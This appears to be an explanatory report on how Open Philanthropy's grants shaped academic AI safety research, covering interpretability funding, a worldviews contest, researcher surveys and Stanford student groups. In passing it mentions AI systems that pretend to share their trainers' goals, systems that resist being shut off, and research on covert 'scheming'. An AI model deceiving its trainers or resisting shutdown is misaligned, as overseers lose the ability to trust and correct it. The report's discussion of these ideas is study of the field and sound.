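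There are also good scientific reasons to work on interpretability. Researchers can record every signal inside an artificial network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and can test an explanation by changing one part and observing the effect. Much of the work uses small, freely available models that a university can afford to run. Beckstead and Bergal worried about systems that behave well in training but competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Looking inside such a system might reveal the problem before that situation arises, even if ordinary testing misses it.

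Those reasons appeal to people who don't depend on philanthropy. Google DeepMind had its own interpretability researchers and could pay for their work itself, so grants don't easily explain its interest. In late 2025 it pulled back from some of their mechanistic work, according to Transformer.

By then Open Philanthropy had also become less enthusiastic about parts of interpretability research. Staff wrote in the 2025 call that people had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that treat a model as a black box. Of the seven areas they grouped under model transparency, their only favourite was applying the techniques to practical problems. They also tried to move researchers away from sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied tool for finding the concepts a network represents, by asking for alternatives.

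Hendrycks isn't neutral, because he has promoted a competing approach that studies broad patterns of activity across a network, but he may still be partly right. The best test would compare professors who narrowly won a grant in 2021 with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group later moved into interpretability. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Funders most likely sped up the growth of a subject that was attractive anyway, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

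### Has anyone changed or buried a result?

There seems to be no documented case of Open Philanthropy making an academic change or withhold an AI safety finding. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody appears to have searched systematically, and a researcher who quietly dropped an unwelcome result would leave no record of it.

The closest allegation of such strings comes from biosecurity. In a late 2023 Politico article, also available as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell claimed that, to secure future grants, her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant ignoring other topics. The centre had received extensive funding from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long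 predated" the first grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential-level risks.

The reply doesn't fully answer Connell, since a centre can have a long-standing interest and still focus on it more when a donor shares it. But even on her account, the pressure came from managers anticipating what the funder wanted, and it affected which topics people studied and how they presented them. She did not allege that anyone falsified or hid a result.

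In the same article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, criticized a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding. The study had suggested that language models could greatly help people develop biological weapons, and Raji objected that anyone could find the same information with Google. If she was right, the study overstated the danger, and its error favored the conclusion the funder would have expected. That doesn't show that the funder caused the error, because researchers who already believe in a danger can fail to compare a model with a search engine no matter who is paying them.

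There is evidence that AI companies interfere directly with research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. There seems to be no similar public account of Open Philanthropy's staff vetting academic papers. Transformer published a long criticism of the field's insularity while Coefficient Giving was its main funder, which is a small piece of evidence against interference by that funder.

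### Fear of losing the next grant

Several of Politico's sources would speak only anonymously. One biosecurity researcher, who called effective altruism's spread through Washington "an epic infiltration", wanted to avoid blowback from funders linked to the movement. Another researcher was afraid of losing funding, and two more feared retaliation from groups that funded their organisations.

These are reports of fear, and Politico gives no example of a researcher who lost a grant for criticising effective altruism. The people concerned worked on biosecurity and AI policy in Washington, so their accounts are also weak evidence of how researchers in computer science departments feel.

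Fear of criticising Open Philanthropy could still be reasonable even if it has never punished anyone. Open Philanthropy dominates philanthropic funding for AI safety, so a researcher who offends it has few other funders to turn to. Funding can also end for reasons unrelated to the recipient. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting carried a notice that the organisation was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. A researcher who loses support this way may find it hard to be sure that earlier criticism played no part.

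Fear also makes it harder to tell whether the money comes with strings, because current recipients are best placed to report pressure and have the most to lose. Connell, who gave her name, had already left the Johns Hopkins centre.

Alexander Berger's reply to Politico was about which subjects Open Philanthropy funds. He said it was a mistake to treat its focus on catastrophic risks as a dismissal of other research, and he acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI. A critic worried about retaliation would have wanted a more specific assurance, such as a promise that criticism wouldn't count against an applicant.

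### Paying people to disagree

Open Philanthropy has paid for arguments against its own views, which is the best evidence that it tolerates dissent. The FTX Future Fund had been running a competition for arguments against its own assumptions about AI when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy then announced a similar contest, which it launched in March 2023 as the AI Worldviews Contest. Entrants tried to change Open Philanthropy's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

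Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that six of the 135 submissions shared $225,000 in prizes, including two first prizes of $50,000. One first prize went to an argument that financial markets don't expect transformative AI in the next 30 years. Another winner put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its trainers' goals, at under 1% by default. At least four of the six disputed part of the case for alarm about AI. The judges also liked some entries for arguing clearly, even though they rejected the conclusions.

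Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the results of a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. The institute published the results just after receiving that commitment. This is stronger evidence than the essay contest, because the institute had millions of dollars at stake, while most essayists had nothing to lose.

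Critics objected that the contest's judges all came from Open Philanthropy. Soon after the launch, one argued that the staff had strong and unusual opinions about AI and that like-minded groups tend to become more convinced of what they already believe. A foundation offering a scientific prize would normally fill most of the panel with outside experts. The organisers answered that they had considered outside judges, but that the contest was meant to improve their own thinking and an outsider would find it hard to judge which entries did so. They shared the worry about groupthink and expected most entries to come from people who saw the world much as the staff did.

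The contest is evidence that Open Philanthropy will reward people who disagree with it, because its own staff judged the entries and awarded the money. The objection has more force if the contest is taken as evidence that Open Philanthropy's view of AI risk can survive the best outside criticism. The organisers themselves recognised that they might miss an excellent point because it was made in an unfamiliar style. Schukraft's post, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, doesn't mention any entry that changed a judge's mind, and a reader asked on its forum page whether one had.

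The sums were also small. The prizes totaled $300,000, less than 1% of the $40 million in the 2025 call, and a one-off prize can't support a laboratory. A professor who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely could win $50,000 for an essay explaining why, but would have had to explain how a project would help prevent such a catastrophe to get up to $1 million for research under the 2021 call.

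## How have machine learning faculty responded to this money?

Some well-known professors have taken Open Philanthropy's money, and some researchers have attacked the movement behind it, but neither is evidence of what a typical professor thinks. The critics journalists quote mostly object to the ideas about AI, or to the people who hold them, rather than to the funder. The largest set of interviews with machine learning researchers had no standard question about funders.

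### What the critics object to

Imagining that the US National Science Foundation had paid for the same work helps to tell these objections apart. That change would remove an objection to the funder, but not an objection to the ideas or to the researchers' behavior.

Timnit Gebru, probably the best-known critic, is a researcher but not a university professor. She used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In 2022 she published an essay in WIRED called "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite it for what they call the distraction argument, which holds that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that AI is already doing, especially to marginalised groups. The complaint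 is partly about money, but it concerns where the money goes more than who gives it, so it would also apply to a government agency that funded the same projects.

Gebru has also objected to the ideas themselves. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said she was mainly interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work humans can.) She and the philosopher Émile Torres have written about a group of overlapping ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a tweet in which Gebru dismissed "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". The post still argues that researchers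 like Gebru should be natural allies of the movement and calls for people to give her as much support as possible.

David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who works on AI risk, told Transformer in late 2025 that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and the wider community worried about human extinction, as "very fringe". He had earlier given some reasons on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. According to Krueger, its users had made poorly supported claims, such as that AI systems might base decisions on what other, imagined AI systems would do. He said this led some established academics to place them at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and feel very sure.

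In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons alignment researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and didn't want to. These are complaints about a community, and a change of donor wouldn't resolve them. Philanthropy may still have contributed, because researchers whose donors read LessWrong can manage without publishing papers that other academics respect, which professors must do to win another government grant.

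Naomi Saphra, then at Harvard's Kempner Institute and about to become a professor at Boston University, compared the suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion" in comments to Transformer. Her comparison, too, is about the community. Transformer also quotes a 2025 paper that likens research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues its own goals, to flawed ape-language studies from about 50 years ago. The paper warns of groupthink because a small, overlapping set of people had written most of the scheming papers. The quoted passage attributes the bias to sincere concern about AI and doesn't mention money.

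Gebru, Krueger and Saphra are a small sample, and only Krueger was a professor when he made the remark above. Transformer was writing about the insularity of AI safety, so its reporter had reason to look for people who could describe it vividly. Krueger was also summarising what other academics used to think. Although his account is decent evidence that scorn existed, it is poor evidence of how common it was, because someone who has spent years defending an unpopular subject may remember open scorn better than indifference.

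Attitudes have also changed. Saphra called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and said that academia had no trouble finding students for it. Open Philanthropy had hoped for something like this when it funded Russell's centre in 2016, but its money may have contributed little. Professors may have changed their minds because of ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, or because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in machine learning, publicly warned the next year that AI could be extremely dangerous.

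### Trying to win researchers over

Saphra's comparison with religious recruitment has some basis, because people close to effective altruism tried to persuade machine learning researchers. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) released 11 paid interviews that included reasons Gates gave researchers to worry about long-term risks from AI, and recommended the transcripts to anyone interested in outreach to the field. Gates was uneasy that some young effective altruists saw researchers as a crowd of "young, influenceable proto-EAs". Gates thought that established researchers already have worked-out views and that changing their minds takes a real conversation with each person.

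Some researchers accepted calls from Arkose, a small organisation that had money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It offered individual calls to professors, doctoral students and industry researchers who might work on AI safety. *Arkose is closing* reports that 179 of these calls came from emailing authors with papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Arkose chose the authors it thought most likely to benefit, and the figure doesn't separate professors from students and company staff. Without the number of emails sent, it is also unclear whether most people accepted the offer.

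*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports a pilot survey that gives a better idea of what put researchers off. Machine learning researchers rated several introductions to AI risk by how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. Essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, came first, followed by a talk by Gates and a piece by Sam Bowman of New York University, and then material by Russell and by John Schulman, who was at OpenAI at the time. Researchers tended not to like the texts by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, and Carlsmith's came last.

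Researchers' preferences among the texts seem more likely to reflect style than distrust of the funder, though nobody varied the author's employer while keeping the text the same. The more popular texts were more technical, less philosophical and addressed directly to machine learning researchers. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, and Cotra led its technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation whose podcast interviewed her. But Russell's centre also depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and readers still preferred his material to Cotra's.

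### What 97 researchers said in 2022

Gates's full set of interviews is the best evidence on what ordinary machine learning researchers thought of AI risk before ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, a summary of the project, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through a random selection of submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and five through other people's recommendations.

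Gates emailed researchers as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow studying their views on AI and its future, and didn't mention AI safety. That should have reduced the number of people who took part because they already cared about the subject. But the sample has only about 15 professors, ten of them assistant professors, compared with 38 doctoral students.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called this argument valid, while 40 gave only other responses. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off, which 55 called valid and 36 did not. Of the academics with a recorded answer on both arguments, 44% accepted both. Researchers in computer vision or language were more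 likely to reject the first argument, and those in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, were more likely to accept it.

So the ideas were contested in 2022 but not widely considered unreasonable. This seems to conflict with Krueger's recollection, but both could be right, because a researcher may accept an argument when a friendly interviewer explains it and still think that the people who spend their careers on it are cranks.

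The interviews contain much less about funding. Gates's main questions covered the benefits and risks of AI, its likely future, the two arguments and whether the researcher would work on alignment. The people who analysed the transcripts listed other themes that at least three interviewees raised. These include the concentration of power and the field's obsession with benchmarks, but not who pays for AI safety. They didn't tag these themes systematically, so somebody may have mentioned a donor.

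Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, so in early 2022 most machine learning researchers probably had no opinion about Open Philanthropy's alignment grants.

Of the 55 people with a recorded answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said that the problem wasn't theirs to solve, that they wanted to see examples in current systems, or that they weren't close enough to the leading research. The summary doesn't list distrust of a funder as a reason. However, nobody had offered these people a grant, and Gates was less likely to ask the question of those who had rejected the arguments, who might have been the most suspicious of funders.

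Gates contacted most of the interviewees again about five months later. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. They were reporting these effects to the person who had tried to interest them in the subject, so they may have overstated them. Still, the replies suggest that many researchers hadn't settled their views, which is another reason to be careful with claims about what "the field" thought.

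### Professors who took the money

It is easier to document who accepted grants. Russell did so twice, and mainstream researchers such as Blei, Klein and Finn took money from the 2021 call. Any concerns about the funder's reputation evidently did not stop them from accepting.

Taking a grant is still weak evidence that a professor trusts the funder. A doctoral student at a leading American university plausibly costs a grant about $100,000 a year, so the average 2021 grant would pay for nearly seven years of a student's work. A professor with students to support might take that money even if the funder's views on human extinction seem silly to them, provided the project is worth doing anyway.

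Professors who wanted to work on alignment also had few other sources of funding. Transformer describes federal agencies as having limited interest in the subject. Starting an application to Open Philanthropy took little effort. Its 2025 process began with an expression of interest, and it advised researchers with defined interests to go straight to the relevant research area descriptions. A professor could therefore apply with a project in mind and ignore most of the funder's beliefs.

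Some grant acceptances are more informative than others. Russell returned to a funder he already knew, so he presumably found its first grant tolerable. Steinhardt helped write part of the 2021 call, which he didn't need to do to get paid. But both men already worked on AI safety, so their behaviour is little guide to the views of professors in other fields, such as computer vision.

Refusals are harder to see than acceptances, because funders publish the grants they make but neither side has much reason to announce a declined offer. A professor who dislikes a funder will usually just not apply.

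A public list of grantees doesn't show why other professors didn't apply. Suppose 1,000 professors could have applied to a call, 100 did, and 23 received grants. The list would contain the same 23 names whether most of the other 900 distrusted the funder or never saw the call, had enough money or worked on something else. It would also reflect the funder's choices among the 100 as much as the professors' choices to apply.

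Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment that shows professors the same call for proposals under different funders' names, such as Coefficient Giving, the National Science Foundation and Google, and asks whether they would apply. Because the topic, amount and overhead would stay the same, a gap in willingness to apply would measure the effect of the funder's name. Asking whether they would mind a colleague taking the money might also reveal objections among professors who need grants too badly to turn one down.

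### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Gebru's criticism is part of a wider split between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint about AI ethics, which they call the scoping argument. Many engineers find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" too vague to guide changes to a model.

Roytburg and Miller measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics research by looking at who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

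They also claim that the connection between the two fields would collapse without a few well-connected people. Their own comparison makes this look less striking. They kept the network the same but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, to see what would happen if the labels were unrelated to who worked with whom.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
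| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row is evidence of a real divide, because safety and ethics authors are harder to connect than chance would predict. The other two rows show that most of the dependence on a few people comes from the structure of the network, because prolific authors sit on many paths in any field. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

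The two fields also overlap more than the 83.1% suggests. Just over half of the authors in the network matched both safety and ethics keywords across their papers, though some may have used a word from the other field only in passing.

Roytburg and Miller say that separate funding streams, conferences and departments help keep AI safety and AI ethics apart. They collected no data on funding, so this is an interpretation. Their safety keywords also include "agentic AI" and "autonomous systems", which many researchers with no link to effective altruism use. Recording the funders acknowledged in each paper would help test the role of funding. If safety authors with effective-altruist grants worked with ethics authors less often than other safety authors did, the money might be widening the gap, but the same pattern would appear if funders chose researchers who were already insular.

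A more recent study, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. It recruited participants mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which draws people from both fields. About 71% of the survey respondents worked in academia, and seven of the 17 interviewees were students. The study is mainly about why researchers in these fields so rarely collect data from people, for example through experiments or interviews, but it also discusses funders.

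Interviewees liked having a shared conference but felt that it still reflected safety more than ethics. A governance researcher with more than ten years' experience made the plainest remark about money, explaining that "the safety groups have money and presence". The researcher was complaining about unequal resources and did not claim that the money corrupts anybody. The complaint also fits the distraction argument, because a researcher in a poorer field can see what the richer one is spending.

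Survey respondents rated how much various barriers had affected their research with human subjects, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. Technical researchers rated lack of funding at 2.1 and those who study AI's effects on society rated it at 2.2. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines on any resource barrier. These ratings don't show that safety researchers feel well funded, but the question covered only research with human subjects, so technical researchers could have had plenty of money for other work.

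That kind of research can be expensive. One interviewee abandoned a study estimated to cost $300,000 after losing a major grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Bo and colleagues argue that funders make things worse when they describe their calls in technical terms, because researchers who study people then conclude that the money isn't for them. Their two examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project from the UK government's AI Security Institute. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funding start to open up to research on AI's social effects.

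Bo and colleagues disclose that they do research with human subjects themselves, so their case for funding more of it should be given somewhat less weight. Their interviewees were probably sympathetic to it too. McLean interviewed AI safety experts, so those interviews don't show how faculty outside the field have responded to the money. McLean did them partly because many opinions in AI safety exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Professors' opinions of a funder are probably even less likely to be published, at least while they or their colleagues might apply to it.

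The students whom Bo and colleagues interviewed usually blamed supervisors or departments for pressure on their choice of research. Professors had more influence over these students' research than any philanthropist did. One student had mentors who opposed working with human subjects. Another, whose supervisor cared only about improving benchmark scores and building AGI, planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research.

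## Why did grants to Stanford and to student groups draw criticism?

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a long story by Nitasha Tiku about students who feared AI might wipe out humanity and about the donors supporting them. Its headline was "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse", according to *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum.

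Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI". It had given more than $1.5 million to two Stanford faculty members, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which supports student research on threats to human survival. AI safety groups had formed on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half. Many of their leaders had received money from a new Open Philanthropy fellowship, which offered undergraduates up to $80,000 a year, $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses.

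Some critics in the story called the movement unscientific, and Gebru repeated her complaint that it distracts from present harms. The new issue was whether a donor should pay to draw students towards a contested idea. None of the critics disputed a particular research finding.

### The Stanford initiative began with a course

Faculty interest at Stanford came before the funding. Luby, an epidemiologist, asked Edwards, who had studied nuclear war and climate change, to help teach a course on preventing human extinction. They first taught it in spring 2019. Open Philanthropy then approached Luby, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

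Effective altruists did help build SERI, the initiative that followed. The president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism helped design its first summer programme, and Open Philanthropy funded 10 to 20 undergraduate projects in it at $7,500 each. Applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal, and climate change was the most common topic. The course covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, so "fixated on the AI apocalypse" is a poor description of how SERI started.

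The main grant came in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists it as $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, speakers, career development and faculty support. Open Philanthropy added $400,000 for the 2022 summer fellowships, paid through a separate nonprofit (Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*), and $630,000 for general support (Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support*). The three sums total about $2.5 million, although the $630,000 may have come after the Post's story.

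Donors also hoped to gain standing from Stanford. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation written for donors in about 2021, cited the university's name as a source of credibility and suggested that other prestigious universities might copy the initiative. The recommendation relied on Open Philanthropy's research, and Founders Pledge disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy, so its endorsement adds little independent evidence.

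### Why the student groups looked like recruitment

The organiser fellowship paid students to interest other students in ideas the funder cared about, whereas a grant to a professor mostly pays for research. Tiku traced this to a strategy that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had described. She wrote that the organisation aimed to build a pipeline of young people who would join top companies and push for change from inside.

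Gabriel Mukobi, who organised the Stanford AI Alignment group in 2022, published a plan, *The Tree of Life*, that used much the same language and compared the group to a tree. Organisers would invite a very wide range of students to an introductory session with free food and books. Those who wanted more would join a reading group, which would also test whether they suited the field. The promising ones would become core members, and the organisers would do everything they could to get them jobs in AI alignment. The main measure of success was how many students entered such careers because of the group.

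Mukobi wanted to reach students "without the direct EA association". According to the Post, his email advertising a for-credit, student-led seminar didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. He also argued in the plan that people can work on alignment without sharing an effective altruist's outlook. If so, he had less reason to mention it. The omission can still look like concealment, and a student deciding whether to join might have wanted to know who was paying for the food.

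The most damaging line in the story was Mukobi's statement that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". In context, "unaligned" seems to mean professors who don't think alignment is worth working on. Tiku included Mukobi's reason, to protect the group's reputation, but left out two qualifications. Organisers would still ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes, and they would avoid further outreach only "until we can establish a more solid reputation". Mukobi also planned to judge the group partly by its standing with AI professors, and hoped that members would publish at mainstream machine learning conferences.

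The full plan is less secretive than the excerpt, but the criticism still holds. The group planned to recruit students before approaching AI professors who doubted the case for alignment, even though those professors were the people on campus best able to find mistakes in it. It also hoped to join SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety to "inherit some of their reputations". That would have given students a sign of academic approval before sceptical academics had examined the ideas.

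How much of this happened is unclear. Three weeks before the Post's story, Mukobi added a note that the group had "diverged significantly" from some of its plans, without saying which.

Edwards told the Post that online forums worked like a form of peer review, because authors revised their posts in response to comments. He liked how readable the posts were, but worried about an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". A journal editor can send a paper to someone who thinks its premise is wrong, whereas a forum post gets comments from whoever chooses to read the forum, and few readers of a forum for people worried about AI will reject the premise.

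### Two professors and a "regular Stanford class"

Luby and Edwards ran the same initiative with the same money but came to different views of AI risk. Luby seemed to find the arguments about AI persuasive, according to Tiku, and had reordered his lessons to help students see the risks as imminent. He said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat. When asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", because too many humans would be involved for another 20 or 30 years. But ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

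Edwards had more reason than Luby to worry about pleasing a donor. Founders Pledge reported that he had no tenured post at Stanford and that grants and gifts supported his work. He still told a national newspaper that the scenario his funder feared most wasn't going to happen in the next few decades. His remarks make it unlikely that the grant bought his agreement, but the example of one outspoken professor near the end of a long career doesn't show that younger researchers felt equally free.

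Edwards also told Tiku that a new postdoctoral fellow would teach a class on alignment in Stanford's computer science department. It would be "a regular Stanford class", not one run by students and outside experts. The student-led seminar already earned course credit, but in a regular class the university appoints the instructor and a department is responsible for the content.

The class was probably CS120, Introduction to AI Safety. Stanford's profile of Max Lamparth, a former postdoctoral fellow, credits him with creating it. The course doesn't seem designed to recruit students to a cause. In autumn 2024 it consisted mainly of technical papers on subjects such as fairness, robustness and interpretability, with lectures called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype" and "Troubles of Anthropomorphizing AI". The course page also warned students that white men in rich countries had written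 much of the work on existential risk and longtermism, and said that the readings came from a broader range of scholars.

But Edwards's phrase was about who controlled the teaching, not who paid for it, and a regular class can still depend on philanthropy. SERI was one of three Stanford bodies that hosted Lamparth, and Luby and Edwards were among his advisers. Around 2021, SERI's parent centre was looking for about $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral fellow who would do research and teach one or two courses on existential risk. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for Lamparth's post.

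### How Open Philanthropy replied

Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, told the Post that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that they share a root cause with the feared catastrophes, which is that AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. He said the larger risks weren't getting enough attention, partly because people saw them as speculative, and compared them to the risk of pandemics before the coronavirus.

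The shared-cause argument fits some present harms better than others. A lender may not intend its software to discriminate. But the story's other example was companies that train models on artists' work without paying. Those models are doing what they were built to do, so solving alignment wouldn't help the artists.

Aaron Gertler, who worked at Open Philanthropy, replied to the story's figures in the forum thread on 6 July. He accepted half a billion dollars as a fair count of eight years of AI spending, if some broader work on effective altruism and existential risk is included. But he said that less than 5% of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, which would be less than $25 million. He added that the $80,000 was for someone working full time in an expensive city, for instance during a gap year, and that most organisers received far less.

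| | Washington Post | Open Philanthropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduate organiser | Up to $80,000 a year | $45,000–$80,000 a year in the US if full time, reduced in proportion for part-time work |
| Group expenses | Up to $100,000 a year | Commonly $2,000–$40,000 a year |
| A typical group's budget | Not given | About $7,500, for food, books, software and a retreat |

The ranges in the table come from Open Philanthropy's published terms, and Gertler quoted the typical budget from an American organiser. A forum commenter later quoted the part-time undergraduate rate as $21 to $27 an hour. At that rate, a student who worked ten hours a week through a 30-week academic year would have earned between $6,300 and $8,100. The total is also modest, since Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* puts grants from 2022 to 2024 at about $6.8 million, some of which went to groups focused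 on effective altruism or rationality.

Gertler's figures show that student leaders were not commonly earning $80,000, but they don't address the concern about influence. Changing a student's career plans can cost very little, and Open Philanthropy believed that student groups were highly effective at it. When it announced changes to the fellowship, Open Philanthropy (2024) wrote that organising "really moves the needle" on whether graduates take jobs with altruistic impact. The funder and its critics agreed that a small amount of money could redirect many careers, but disagreed about whether that was good.

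### Is it normal to pay students for this?

Some of what Open Philanthropy paid for is ordinary. Universities and government agencies often pay undergraduates several thousand dollars for a summer of research, so SERI's $7,500 stipends were unusual mainly in their subject. Technology companies sponsor hackathons and engineering clubs partly because they want to hire the members. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal network with philanthropic backing, supports student chapters at law schools across the United States. All of these commonly offer free food and a route into a career.

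Paying undergraduates to run the club is less common. Open Philanthropy found that stipends for part-time organising were "fairly unusual" among university groups in other fields, though it gave no figures. A commenter on its announcement said that almost every other student society uses volunteers for these tasks. Some companies pay students to advertise their products on campus, and critics suspected that the stipends served roughly the same purpose.

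The source of the money may matter too. Stanford Critical AI, which studies how AI affects power, ethics and governance, launched in March 2026 with a grant from the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics. It also has a point of view and outside help to spread it, but a university centre chose to support it, whereas the organiser fellowship let a donor pick student leaders directly.

### What changed after 2023

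Open Philanthropy stopped accepting applications for undergraduate stipends at the end of 2024. It had surveyed the organisers it funded and found that stipends increased their motivation and working hours. But organisers also said that people on campus often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention the payments to other students. Staff decided that organisers with unconventional ideas shouldn't also have to defend their pay. They kept stipends for graduate students and continued to pay for group expenses.

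This is unusually direct evidence that the money itself hurt the groups' standing, and it comes from a funder with no incentive to exaggerate the problem. But it reflects only the impressions of paid organisers. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the survey, say what faculty thought, or mention the Post's story as a reason.

Some effective altruists opposed the change. One commenter, Habryka, argued that giving up a cost-effective use of money to look frugal was close to deception and would damage the movement's reputation in the long run. Another worried that unpaid organising would favour students from wealthier families, and suggested keeping stipends for those with financial need. Students who can't afford to work unpaid would miss out on experience that can help them get a job in the field.

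In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the programme and handed most support for AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for the field. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the replacement, which gives each group $500 to start and then a budget drawn up with a mentor. Organisers spend the money through a card with a limit instead of receiving it in their own bank accounts, and only selected graduate students may receive stipends. Kairos expected to fund groups at about the same level as before. The change puts another organisation between the donor and the students, but Kairos isn't independent of Open Philanthropy, which gave it $886,285 for its work with university groups (Open Philanthropy, *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*).

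The student groups have continued to grow. Students at the University of California, San Diego, registered an AI alignment group in September 2025 (UC San Diego, 2025). In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) reported that more than 15 members had gone into AI safety roles in what they called an outlier year. That is the group's own count, and some of those students might have found such jobs anyway.

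SERI is still running at Stanford. In 2025 it offered Stanford students a ten-week paid research fellowship, and in April 2026 it held a one-day symposium on emerging technologies, for which in-person registration filled up. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists Stuart Russell as the first speaker and Luby as the last, with sessions on nuclear weapons, energy and biodefence as well as AI.

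No university is widely known to have refused Open Philanthropy's money for AI safety or limited how much its students could accept, though a quiet refusal could easily have gone unnoticed. Much of the funding for organisers went to individual students as personal grants, which universities may not have had to approve.

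## Can a funder with ties to AI companies count as independent?

Machine learning professors who don't want to depend on a philanthropist can often get money from a technology company instead. A foundation is attractive by comparison because it has no product to protect. But the couple who financed Open Philanthropy also put money into OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic employees may soon give away more than the couple ever has.

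### How many professors had taken company money

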